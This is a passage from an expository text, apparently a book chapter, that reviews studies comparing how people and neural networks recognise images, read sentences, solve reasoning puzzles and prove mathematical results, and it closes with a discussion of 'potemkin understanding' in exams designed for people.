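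Shape bias also leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. A network that gave the shape nine times, the texture once and some other answer 90 times would have a shape bias of 90 per cent. Even in an accurate network, a high figure shows only that the network usually follows shape when the two cues conflict. It doesn't show how the network gets from an outline to "dog", or which cue it uses on an ordinary photograph, where both match the same answer.

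### What makes two objects alike

Shape and texture are cues that researchers chose in advance. A team including Florian Mahner and Martin Hebart tried to find out which properties people and networks use without choosing them beforehand, according to the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way humans do?*

The researchers began with about five million human judgements on pictures of 1,854 objects. In each trial, a person saw three objects, such as a guitar, an elephant and a chair, and picked the odd one out. Someone who picks the elephant presumably thinks the guitar and the chair have more in common, perhaps because people make both. An algorithm then looked for a set of properties, which the researchers call dimensions, that would account for the choices. They collected the same kind of judgements from several image networks and applied the algorithm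 to those too.

At first the two sets of dimensions looked very similar. Both included visual properties, such as being round or white, and properties to do with meaning, such as being related to animals or fire. The researchers then tested the networks' dimensions by checking which parts of a picture mattered for a dimension, generating new pictures to fit it, and editing pictures to remove it. All of these tests suggested that the dimensions made sense.

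Only a direct comparison with the human dimensions showed how rough the match was. The network's "animal-related" dimension left out many animals and included many things that were not animals. Networks also relied more on how objects look, while people relied more on what the objects are and what they know about them.

Labels can therefore make a network seem more human than it is. A researcher who sees mostly animals in the top pictures for a dimension will naturally call it "animal-related", the same name they would give a human dimension. Labels for the chess concepts that probes found in AlphaZero may mislead in the same way. The rough match is also a reason for caution about the hypothesis that capable systems converge on the same representations, since a good overall match can hide many individual differences.

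The study is weaker evidence about how people and networks recognise objects. Deciding that a guitar belongs with a trumpet requires knowing that both make music, and a network trained only on labelled photographs has had little chance to learn that. Mahner may well be right that networks often use "fundamentally different strategies" even when they seem to recognise objects as people do, but part of the difference could be that people know more about the objects.

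### Predicting neurons from a network

Comparing activity inside a network with activity in a brain looks like a more direct test. Researchers usually show a monkey pictures while recording neurons in its inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area important for recognising objects. They put the same pictures through a network and record the activity of its units. For each neuron, they fit a formula that predicts its response from a weighted sum of the units' activity, much like the probes used to look for chess concepts in AlphaZero. The score is the share of the variation in the neuron's responses to new pictures that the formula predicts.

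Good networks explain about half of this variation, which still leaves large errors. Variance depends on the square of the difference, so if a neuron's response typically differs from its average by 10 spikes a second, explaining half the variance reduces the typical error only to about 7. The test pictures are also often of the same kind as those used for fitting. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* tests whether the predictions of 38 networks hold up on other kinds of picture.

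If no network could predict a neuron's responses, that would be good evidence that networks and brains represent pictures differently. A successful prediction is harder to interpret, because the fitted weights let researchers pick out the useful units and ignore the rest. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting* points out that a good match may come from the network's design, its training or the fitting itself.

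Language models illustrate the problem. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell et al., 2024) compared how well vision models and language models predicted activity in the visual areas of four people and six macaques, who had all looked at the same 1,000 captioned pictures. The models' results followed very similar patterns in the two species. Since macaques have no language, Conwell et al. suggest that language models can predict visual activity because the structure of the visual world also shows up in text. A program that processes only captions has some of the same information about what is in the picture, but it can't be going through the steps by which a monkey gets from light on its retina to recognising a bird.

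Even network units that look like obvious counterparts of brain areas may not be. The human brain has regions that respond especially to faces, bodies or places, and networks develop units that respond in similar ways. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* tested predicting activity in these regions without the matching units, and then with those units alone, and found that the units were neither necessary nor sufficient for the predictions.

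How well a network predicts neural activity also depends on what the monkey is doing. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, networks predicted neural activity better when monkeys merely looked at pictures than when they performed a recognition task. The difference was greater 170 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared than at 70 to 100 milliseconds. One likely reason is that signals in a brain loop back and change processing at earlier stages, while many image networks pass signals only forwards. If so, these networks may model the brain's early response to a picture better than its later processing.

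### Predicting the network from neurons

In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, Kohitij Kar's group at York University in Toronto reversed the usual test by measuring how well neurons predict a network's units. If a network and a brain represented pictures in the same way, prediction should work about equally well in both directions.

Suppose a network has one unit that tracks how round an object is and another that tracks the colour of the background, while a brain has only a neuron for roundness. A formula can predict the neuron's activity perfectly from the two units by giving the background unit a weight of zero. In the other direction, the neuron's activity can predict the roundness unit but not the background unit. The usual test measures only the first direction, so it would give a perfect score even though half of what the network represents has no match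 in the brain.

According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), Kar's group used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces and chairs, against various backgrounds. Another 300 showed the same kinds of object in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), a preprint of the study, Muzellec and Kar report that networks which explained about 50 per cent of the variance in the neurons often contained units whose activity could not be predicted from the neurons. They found no such imbalance between two monkeys.

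Recording only a small fraction of the neurons in IT doesn't explain why some units seem to have no counterpart there. The researchers recorded only a small fraction in each monkey too, yet prediction between monkeys worked equally well in both directions. The comparison between monkeys doesn't rule out that some of the units match neurons in other parts of the brain, such as earlier visual areas.

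*Beyond One-Way Mapping*, a related conference abstract, compared the tenth of a network's units that were best predicted from neurons with the tenth that were worst predicted. The best-predicted units were better at predicting how accurately both people and macaques told objects apart. The imbalance between the two directions appeared in four different network designs.

Kar concludes that networks solve visual tasks partly with internal strategies that the brain may not use. This is plausible, but the network might hardly use the units whose activity can't be predicted from that of neurons. Switching those units off would help settle the question. If the network still recognises objects just as well, they aren't an important part of its method.

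Both directions of the test also depend on how flexible a formula researchers allow. With a very flexible formula, almost anything can predict anything else, while a very strict one might fail even to predict one monkey's brain activity from another's. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose using the strictest kind of formula that still works between real animals. This seems sensible for the same reason as comparing a network's κ with the agreement between people. The network has to match real animals only as closely as they match each other.

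Researchers can also use a network to control neurons by having it design pictures that should raise or lower a neuron's firing by a chosen amount, then showing them to a monkey and recording the response. According to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), this harder test revealed differences between leading models that had seemed to predict brain activity equally well. A model can do well on ordinary photographs by relying on a feature that usually appears alongside the one a neuron responds to, but the pictures it designs are then likely to fail to change the neuron's firing as intended.

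Neuroscientists still disagree about whether large models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes the disagreement. A model could predict the response of every neuron in IT without explaining how IT works, because researchers might not understand the model either.

### Making networks more like people

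If networks and people differ because of how networks learn, changing the training should reduce the difference. Adding noise made ResNet-50 rely more on shape, but had little effect on which pictures it missed. Blurring may do more, since *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* reports that it brings models' behaviour closer to people's. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) varies the training goal and finds that networks match people best when they combine learning to tell categories apart with learning to model what the pictures look like. Muzellec and Kar also found that the training goal affects how well neurons can predict a network's units.

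A network can become more accurate without working more like a person. Li and colleagues trained a network on the same distortions they used in their test, and its accuracy on pictures covered with stickers rose from 25 to 67 per cent. They think it probably used cues that people don't use. That wouldn't matter to a company that only wants a network to recognise partly hidden objects.

Developers could also train a network directly on human judgements, such as the five million odd-one-out choices. This might help a program that has to sort pictures as its users would, but a high score on similar choices would then show mainly that the training had worked. Human-like pauses prove little about a machine that has learned to imitate people for the same reason. Better evidence of a shared method would be a closer match on measures the training didn't reward, such as whether the network misidentifies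 the same distorted pictures as people do, or how well its units' activity can be predicted from the activity of a monkey's neurons.

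## Language, reasoning and mathematics

The best image networks now recognise distorted pictures at least as well as people do, but they get different pictures wrong. Language models have also overtaken people at several tasks that involve words and arguments. Researchers have used reading times, brain scans, solving times and published proofs to compare how people and models do these tasks. The problems that are hard for people match those that are hard for models fairly well, but this is weaker evidence of a shared method than it seems.

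### Predicting the next word too well

People read a word faster when it is predictable. After "I purchased a", they expect "banana" much more than "cassowary". Psychologists used to measure how predictable a word was by asking people to complete the sentence. That doesn't work for rare words, because they would have to ask millions of people before enough of them said "cassowary". Language models became a convenient substitute because they give a probability for every word.

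Oh and Linzen (2025) report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that language models that predicted text better at first also matched human reading times better. From about 2022 the relationship reversed, because newer models can predict words that surprise most readers.

Researchers usually convert a word's probability P into its surprisal, −log₂ P, and expect reading time to rise with surprisal. Suppose a sentence begins "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" and the next word is "Tupelo". If a reader gives "Tupelo" a probability of 0.001, its surprisal is about 10 bits and the reader will probably slow down. If a model has memorised the fact and gives the word a probability of 0.9, its surprisal is 0.15 bits, so the model predicts almost no slowing.

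Oh and Linzen attribute the difference between language models and human readers to the models' better memory of both their training data and the text they are processing. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models also forget much less of what they were trained on, and they have exact access to earlier words in a text, even thousands of words back. People have much more trouble than the models' probabilities predict with sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" and "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb.

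When researchers restrict a model's access to earlier words, or train it on less text, its probabilities generally match reading times better. Memory is therefore a plausible cause of the mismatch, which fits the argument that people and models work under different constraints. A reader with limited short-term memory may have to settle on one interpretation early, while a model can keep several open. But a model with a weaker memory could still arrive at human-like probabilities by steps that no reader uses.

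The mismatch may also depend on which layer of the model researchers take the probabilities from, which is normally the last. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues argued in 2025 that probabilities from the inner layers of large models match human reading at least as well as those from small models do. If they are right, a large model may form a fairly humanlike prediction in its inner layers before producing a superhuman one in the last.

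HealthDay's *Study finds human language processing mirrors how AI understands words* (2026) reports that when people listened to a story, their later brain responses matched deeper layers of language models. This suggests that brains and language models both build up meaning in stages. The similarity is fairly loose, though, since any system that starts with separate words and ends with the meaning of a story probably has to do the simpler work first.

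### The same words in a different order

Ordinary stories are a poor test of whether brains and models represent meaning alike. Two sentences in a story usually contain different words, so a program that ignores word order altogether can still tell them apart. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, avoided this problem by writing sentences that share most of their words. (This is James Fodor, not the philosopher Jerry Fodor.)

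Researchers scanned the brains of 30 people who each read 108 sentences, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added or replaced a detail. Others swapped the roles of people or things, as if the director had brought the equipment to the cameraman, which changes the meaning but keeps nearly all the words.

For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar the two representations were in each of several computer models. The score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities. In a separate experiment, 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table gives the results for pairs that share most of their words.

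| How the computer represents a sentence | Match with brain activity | Match with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of its words, ignoring order | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Language networks (average of five) | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Diagram of how its parts are related | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Word meanings sorted by role, such as doer or receiver | 0.07 | 0.70 |

The networks matched brain activity better than the simple average did, but worse than the two systems that explicitly record who did what. In matching people's ratings, they came between those two systems. The networks treated swapped sentences as more alike than the brain did. Fodor and colleagues conclude that these networks don't combine words and structure into a representation of the whole sentence the way the brain does.

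There are good reasons not to put much weight on this result. Even the best match with brain activity was tiny, at 0.07. People's own ratings of the sentences also had almost no correlation with brain activity, which Fodor and colleagues call surprising. If people's judgements of meaning don't match these brain patterns, a network's failure to match them is weak evidence about whether it captures meaning. The system with the best score also relied on the language model GPT-4 to work out the role of each word.

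When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were, its answers correlated with people's at 0.84, higher than for any system in the table. They accept that language models can work out who did what to whom. But they measured one list of numbers extracted from each network for each sentence, and a network might answer questions about the sentence using information that this list leaves out.

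*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews work on how natural a sentence sounds. When people read a passage before the sentence, even an irrelevant one, their ratings move towards the middle of the scale. Jang and colleagues found that a picture has little or no such effect on people, but does affect models that process both pictures and text. They suggest that people can easily ignore a picture, while the models treat it as part of the context. Without a picture, one of these models predicted people's ratings with a correlation of 0.89, which shows that a model can closely match people on ordinary sentences and still handle context differently.

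### Problems that take longer

Reasoning models are language models that developers train, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, November 2025), Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT asked whether these models write most on the problems that take people longest.

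Researchers gave people and models seven kinds of problem. They measured people's response time and counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the models' chain of thought, because a model's running time depends too much on its hardware. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and problems from the ARC challenge took the most. In ARC, the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

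*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports correlations between people's times and DeepSeek-R1's token counts on seven kinds of problem. Within a single kind, the correlation averaged 0.57, which means that the token counts account for about a third of the variation in people's times. Between the averages for the seven kinds, it was 0.97. The higher figure is less informative, because it rests on only seven points and most people would guess that puzzles with coloured grids take longer than sums.

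Nobody trained the models to take longer where people do. The match also doesn't seem to come just from imitating the style of careful reasoning. Hu and Wang cite an experiment with smaller models that learned by imitating the written reasoning of reasoning models. The smaller models still wrote at length, but their average correlation with people's times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. Rewarding correct answers apparently leads a model to write more where a problem needs more work. This supports the view that people and models face some of the same pressures, but they could still be solving the problems in different ways.

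### Why equal difficulty need not mean equal steps

Suppose two people each look up a name in an alphabetical list. One reads every name from the top. The other opens the list in the middle, discards the half that can't contain the name, and repeats this until one name is left.

| Names in the list | Most names the first person reads | Halvings the second person makes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3 |
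| 64 | 64 | 6 |
| 512 | 512 | 9 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 12 |

Both methods take longer on longer lists. On the logarithmic scales that Hu and Wang use for times and token counts, the correlation between the last two columns is 0.98, even though the methods have almost nothing in common. The difference is clear from the actual step counts, because one column grows 512-fold and the other only fourfold. That comparison is much harder to make between a person and a model, because nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a second of human thought.

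Hu and Wang describe several published objections to the MIT study. One critic, Dujmović, compared a bird with a car to argue that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were defending the match at the "rational" level, not the level of the algorithm. In Marr's terms, their claim is about what a problem requires of any good solver. Their study is good evidence for that claim, but they don't offer it as evidence that people and models take the same steps.

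More detailed comparisons can come closer to showing whether machines and people follow the same steps. Hu and Wang tested which changes make arithmetic harder for two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared subtraction with addition, sums that need a carry with sums that don't, three numbers with two, and two digits with one. In 47 of 48 tests, the models wrote more for the version that takes people longer. But most of these changes would require more writing under almost any method. The carry is the most interesting case, because a method that never carries might not need extra text. Carrying reliably slowed people when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words. The larger model showed the same pattern, but the result for the two models together could have been due to chance.

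Token counts also include text that doesn't contribute to the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, researchers at the company Goodfire used probes to find out when a model had settled on its answer. Models often kept writing after that point, and stopping them early saved up to 68 per cent of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the written reasoning hardly affected performance. If much of the text is padding, a token count can still rise with difficulty, but it doesn't measure the number of reasoning steps.

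### Shared mistakes about short stories

A model might learn which problems look hard and write more about them without doing any more work. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) tried to rule this out with problems whose difficulty doesn't show on the surface. Each problem gives the beginning and end of a short story and asks which of two events better explains what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The choices are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the official answer is the phone.

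Arthur gave 160 such problems to 120 people, each of whom answered 40. The correlation between people's times and models' token counts, corrected for length, ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. It was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model told to think step by step, but its gap from the related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could easily have been due to chance. It therefore isn't clear that reasoning training makes models more human-like on these problems.

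People and models also tended to miss the same problems. People correctly answered 82.5 per cent of the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8 per cent of those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models are reasoning about the stories instead of recalling the answers. But each question had two options, so 47.8 per cent means that people were almost evenly divided. Some of these stories may have two reasonable explanations, or an official answer that many people would dispute. Any two sensible readers would then appear to share mistakes, whatever methods they used.

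### The same score, with different strengths

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) splits a task into two parts and measures how well people and models do each one. The player sees four buttons. Pressing one produces red or green. One button gives red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is unusual. In each round, up to three buttons may be unavailable.

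Each button starts with a 25 per cent chance of being the unusual one. If the player presses button A and gets red, the chance for A rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 37.5 per cent

A second red from A raises it to 52 per cent, while a green on the first press would have cut it to about 6 per cent. The best strategy is always to press the available button currently most likely to be the unusual one, and to name the most likely button at the end. A player who does this wins 67.8 per cent of games.

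People won about 61 per cent of games, roughly the same as GPT-5 mini, one of the best models. To find out why players lost, the researchers calculated how often each player would have won by making the best possible use of the evidence they had collected. Suppose a player wins 60 per cent of games, but could have won 65 per cent with the same evidence and 67.8 per cent by also choosing the best buttons. That player lost 5 points through poor use of the evidence and 2.8 through a poor choice of buttons.

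Several models matched or beat people at using the evidence, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press. Longer reasoning improved the models' results by an average of 10.9 points on using the evidence, but only 3.0 points on choosing buttons. Although the 61 per cent alone doesn't show it, people and the best models reach similar scores with different strengths, so they can't be playing in quite the same way.

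Another experiment looked for the effects of mental strain. When people are busy with something else, they rely more on what is plausible and less on grammar. They may take "the cocktail blended the bartender" to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, inserted pieces of sums between the words of such sentences and asked seven models what the sentences meant. In one condition the models had to solve the sums, and in another they could ignore them.

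Three models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, became worse at implausible sentences mainly when they had to solve the sums. The other four became worse even when the numbers were only clutter they could ignore. In a small trial with people, the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 percentage points without sums and 6.4 with them, but only 14 of the 33 participants passed the checks for inclusion.

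When reading gets difficult, the first three models and people may well share the strategy of falling back on what usually happens. The difficulty probably has different causes, though, because a person doing sums begins to forget the sentence, whereas a language model still has access to every word.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. The researchers tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed to zero on larger ones. Near the point of collapse, they also began to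 write less, although they had room to write more.

A simple rule solves the puzzle. To move n discs, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked models for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, they could write one. Most people who know the rule would also give up long before writing out all 32,767 moves, and nobody would conclude that they didn't understand it.

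The Apple paper's finding that models wrote less near the point of collapse was more interesting, because it suggested that models give up on hard problems. But this doesn't seem to be a general pattern. *OckBench* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models mostly wrote more as problems got harder, and often kept writing at length on problems they rarely solved. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics that experts had worked on for decades without success, so the Apple paper's claim about what models can do is now mainly of historical interest.

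A puzzle with a short solution gives better evidence about how a solver reaches an answer. According to The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*, researchers compared more than 170,000 pieces of written reasoning from models with reasoning from people. On one chessboard puzzle, a person found a short argument based on the colours of the squares, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens.

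In the best-known puzzle of this kind, two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver tries to cover the other 62 squares with dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. This is impossible because every domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Thinking of the colours can save the solver hours of trying arrangements.

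The study found more of this kind of rethinking in people's reasoning than in the models', especially on open-ended problems, where the models tended to work forwards step by step from the given facts. This finding is more relevant to method than a token count, but it still depends on what people and models write down.

### Open problems in mathematics

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with a spacing of one unit gives about 2n such pairs, because most points have four neighbours at that distance and each pair involves two points. Reducing the spacing to a fifth of a unit gives about 6n pairs, because most points then have 12 others exactly one unit away. Four of these lie straight along the rows and columns, and eight lie three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². By choosing the spacing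 carefully, Erdős made the number grow slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's report that month, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…*. The proof doesn't show how the model found the idea. The model could have tried a great many approaches or seen early on which one would work.

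*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared AI writing on 11 problems, including this one, with 58 human papers on the same problems. AI sources had reported a solution or substantial progress on each problem. Ding trained classifiers on other texts to recognise certain emphases. For instance, one learned to distinguish reviews from papers that prove theorems, and Ding used it to measure how strongly a text presents a problem as solved. The table shows how far the AI accounts differed from the human papers, in standard deviations of the human scores.

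| Emphasis | AI accounts minus human papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connecting different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Explaining methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |
| Stating assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Raising further questions | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |

Ding stresses that these are differences between published texts, not between ways of thinking. Some may reflect whether the problem had been solved rather than whether a person or an AI worked on it. The human papers dealt with problems that AI sources only later reported as solved or advanced, so most of them couldn't report a solution. Mathematicians who have made partial progress will naturally write about their methods, the limits of their results and what to try next. It would be fairer to compare the AI accounts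 with papers in which people solved a famous problem.

### Two ways to prove a theorem

Researchers can compare proofs more directly. Euclid's *Elements*, an ancient geometry textbook, suits this well because each proof builds on earlier results. One early theorem is that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. Euclid proved it by extending the two sides and comparing two pairs of triangles. Pappus, a later Greek mathematician, compared the triangle with its own mirror image. Both proofs use the rule that two triangles match if two sides and the angle between them match, but Euclid's also relies on an earlier result about cutting off equal lengths.

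*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares which earlier results AI systems and people cite when they prove Euclid's theorems. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs, and this held across models. AI and human proofs were more likely to differ on more complex theorems.

This is better evidence of different methods than a difference in writing style, because proofs that use different earlier results follow different reasoning. But a finished proof may not show how it was discovered. The result would also be more informative alongside a measure of how similar two people's proofs are, since human proofs also differ from each other, as those of Euclid and Pappus do.

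Mathematical results are also getting harder to classify as purely human or purely AI. The collection *OpenFrontiers* (2026) includes 110 recently solved problems. For 55, the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics. For another 36, it credits people but discloses help from AI, and for the remaining 19 it discloses no AI involvement. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives counts from a public list of AI work on Erdős's problems up to the end of June 2026. The list had about 60 entries for AI working more or less alone, with no comparable earlier work identified, and about twice as many for significant collaboration between people and AI.

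### Solving a problem and understanding it

The largest effort so far looks nothing like how a mathematician works. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with a smooth outside force, can break down in finite time. Sunehag (2026) recounts in *From Grind to Grasp* that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. They produced about 130 billion tokens, which would take one person more than 700 years to read without a break.

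Even here, the central idea may have come partly from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work.

According to Sunehag, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued days before the announcement that solving famous problems is mainly a proxy for developing understanding and insight. Tao thought a solution would add almost nothing to mathematics if it came from an autonomous system with enormous computing power whose workings were hidden from the public. He and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the best-known prize in mathematics, also signed a declaration that raised similar concerns.

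Sunehag, of Google DeepMind, separates "grind" from "grasp". A solver with more grasp needs less work to reach the same result. By this standard, a proof improves people's grasp if they can reuse its ideas to solve related problems with less effort, however much computing went into finding it. The fluid-flow proof may meet this standard. In a paper posted the day after OpenAI's release, researchers used a language model to build on the result, and another study explained part of the construction more accessibly.

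Tao is concerned about the value of a proof, but secrecy also prevents anyone from comparing methods. A computer can check a proof without a record of how somebody found it. To learn whether the agents worked like mathematicians, researchers would need the agents' failed attempts and messages as well as the finished proof. They would need similar records from people, who seldom publish their failed attempts either.

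### Which findings bear on method?

The most common similarity between people and models is that the same problems are hard for both. This similarity reveals the least about method, because a problem that requires more work will usually take longer by any method. Shared errors are more informative if the correct answer is clear and the wrong answer is odd, but it is not obvious that Arthur's stories met these conditions.

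The differences in memory are more informative because they point to a particular cause. Models remember far more than readers do, and reducing their access to earlier words brings their predictions closer to human reading times. This suggests that some of the difference lies in the resources that people and models have, so a person with perfect recall might read more like a model. In the button game, the models could use the evidence well but still chose the wrong buttons to press, which memory alone doesn't readily explain.

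The evidence about word order concerns representations, which are part of a method, but the brain measurements were too weak to settle much. The differences in how people and AI write about mathematics are the weakest evidence about method, since two mathematicians could solve a problem the same way and write very different papers about it. None of these studies traced a model's internal steps through a long argument the way Lindsey and colleagues traced them for 36 + 59, so we know much more about which problems are hard for models than about how models solve them.

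## What tests made for people show about machines

Developers often test language models on exams written for people, such as university entrance tests, medical exams and mathematics competitions. Examiners can ask only a tiny share of the possible questions, but that is usually enough because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. A pupil who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single haiku reveals the mistake. Examiners know the common misunderstandings and choose questions to catch them, and they can ignore the countless others that no person has.

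A language model might be able to pass an exam without understanding the subject, and the examiners' experience with people wouldn't help them notice.

### When a short exam is enough

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, express this reasoning mathematically. They take all the texts relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An interpretation f gives each text the value 1 if it counts as an example of the concept and 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people can have, and M the set that language models can have. A set of questions S is a keystone if no smaller part of it would do and

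any f in H that agrees with f* on every question in S is f* itself

A person who answers the whole keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept.

If M and H are the same set, the exam works for models too. A model that answers every question in S correctly has an interpretation f in M, and therefore in H. Since f agrees with f* on all of S, it is f* by the definition of a keystone. But if models can have interpretations that people can't, f may lie outside H, and then the definition doesn't apply to it. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets the keystone right but has the wrong interpretation. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were fronts with nothing behind them.

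For example, an exam on leap years might ask only whether 1900 and 2000 were leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. The table shows the answers given by the correct rule and by three misunderstandings for those two years and for 2100, which is not on the exam.

| Interpretation | 1900 | 2000 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | no | yes | no |
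| A: every fourth year | yes | yes | yes |
| B: every fourth year, but never one ending in 00 | no | no | no |
| C: every fourth year except 1900 | no | yes | yes |

Suppose an exam asks whether 1900 and 2000 were leap years, and that people either know the rule or believe one of two things: that every fourth year is a leap year, or that century years never are. Anyone with the first belief gets only 1900 wrong, and anyone with the second gets only 2000 wrong, so the exam needs both questions. A person who answers both correctly knows the rule. A model might pass without knowing it. Few people would believe that 1900 is the only exception to the four-year pattern, but a model might pick this up from texts that mention 1900 as a curiosity and seldom discuss 2100. It would then get 2100 wrong.

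These two questions show how much it helps to know what mistakes people make. Someone who believes A is wrong about only three years between 2001 and 2400. An examiner who asked about 100 different years chosen at random from that period would miss all three about four times in ten, while the question about 1900 reveals the mistake every time. Random questions work for any method, though, and so does the rule that puts the failure rate below 3/n after n trials without a failure. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model's score on a random sample of exam questions predicts its score on more questions of the same kind, but most people who use a model want it for other tasks.

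Mancoridis and colleagues also make the stronger claim that exams for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts the way people do. Their proof doesn't support this. Suppose a model treated the odd-numbered years as the leap years. No person believes that, but the model would still get the question about 2000 wrong. The exam fails only if a model can misunderstand the concept and still answer these particular questions correctly.

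### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias to find out whether such misunderstandings exist. They used each concept's definition as its keystone, reasoning that a person who can define a haiku knows what one is. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then had them use the concepts they had defined correctly by judging whether something was an example, writing one on request, or editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

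| Task | Failure rate, all models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generating | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.52 (Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-R1) |

For classifying, the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers, so that 1 means no better than guessing, which is right half the time. A figure of 0.55 means that the models were wrong about 28 per cent of the time.

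In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that they didn't. A person who misunderstood rhyme would have thought their own lines rhymed. To measure how common such contradictions were, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then judge it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time and o3-mini less than 2 per cent.

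This inconsistency is a problem for the formal account as well as for GPT-4o. In that account, an interpretation gives each text one verdict, so a model whose verdict on the same text varies doesn't have an interpretation. When testing such a model, asking each question several times and in several ways matters more than which questions are chosen.

All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have long since replaced them, so the failure rates don't describe current models. The argument about exams doesn't depend on those rates.

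### Would people do better?

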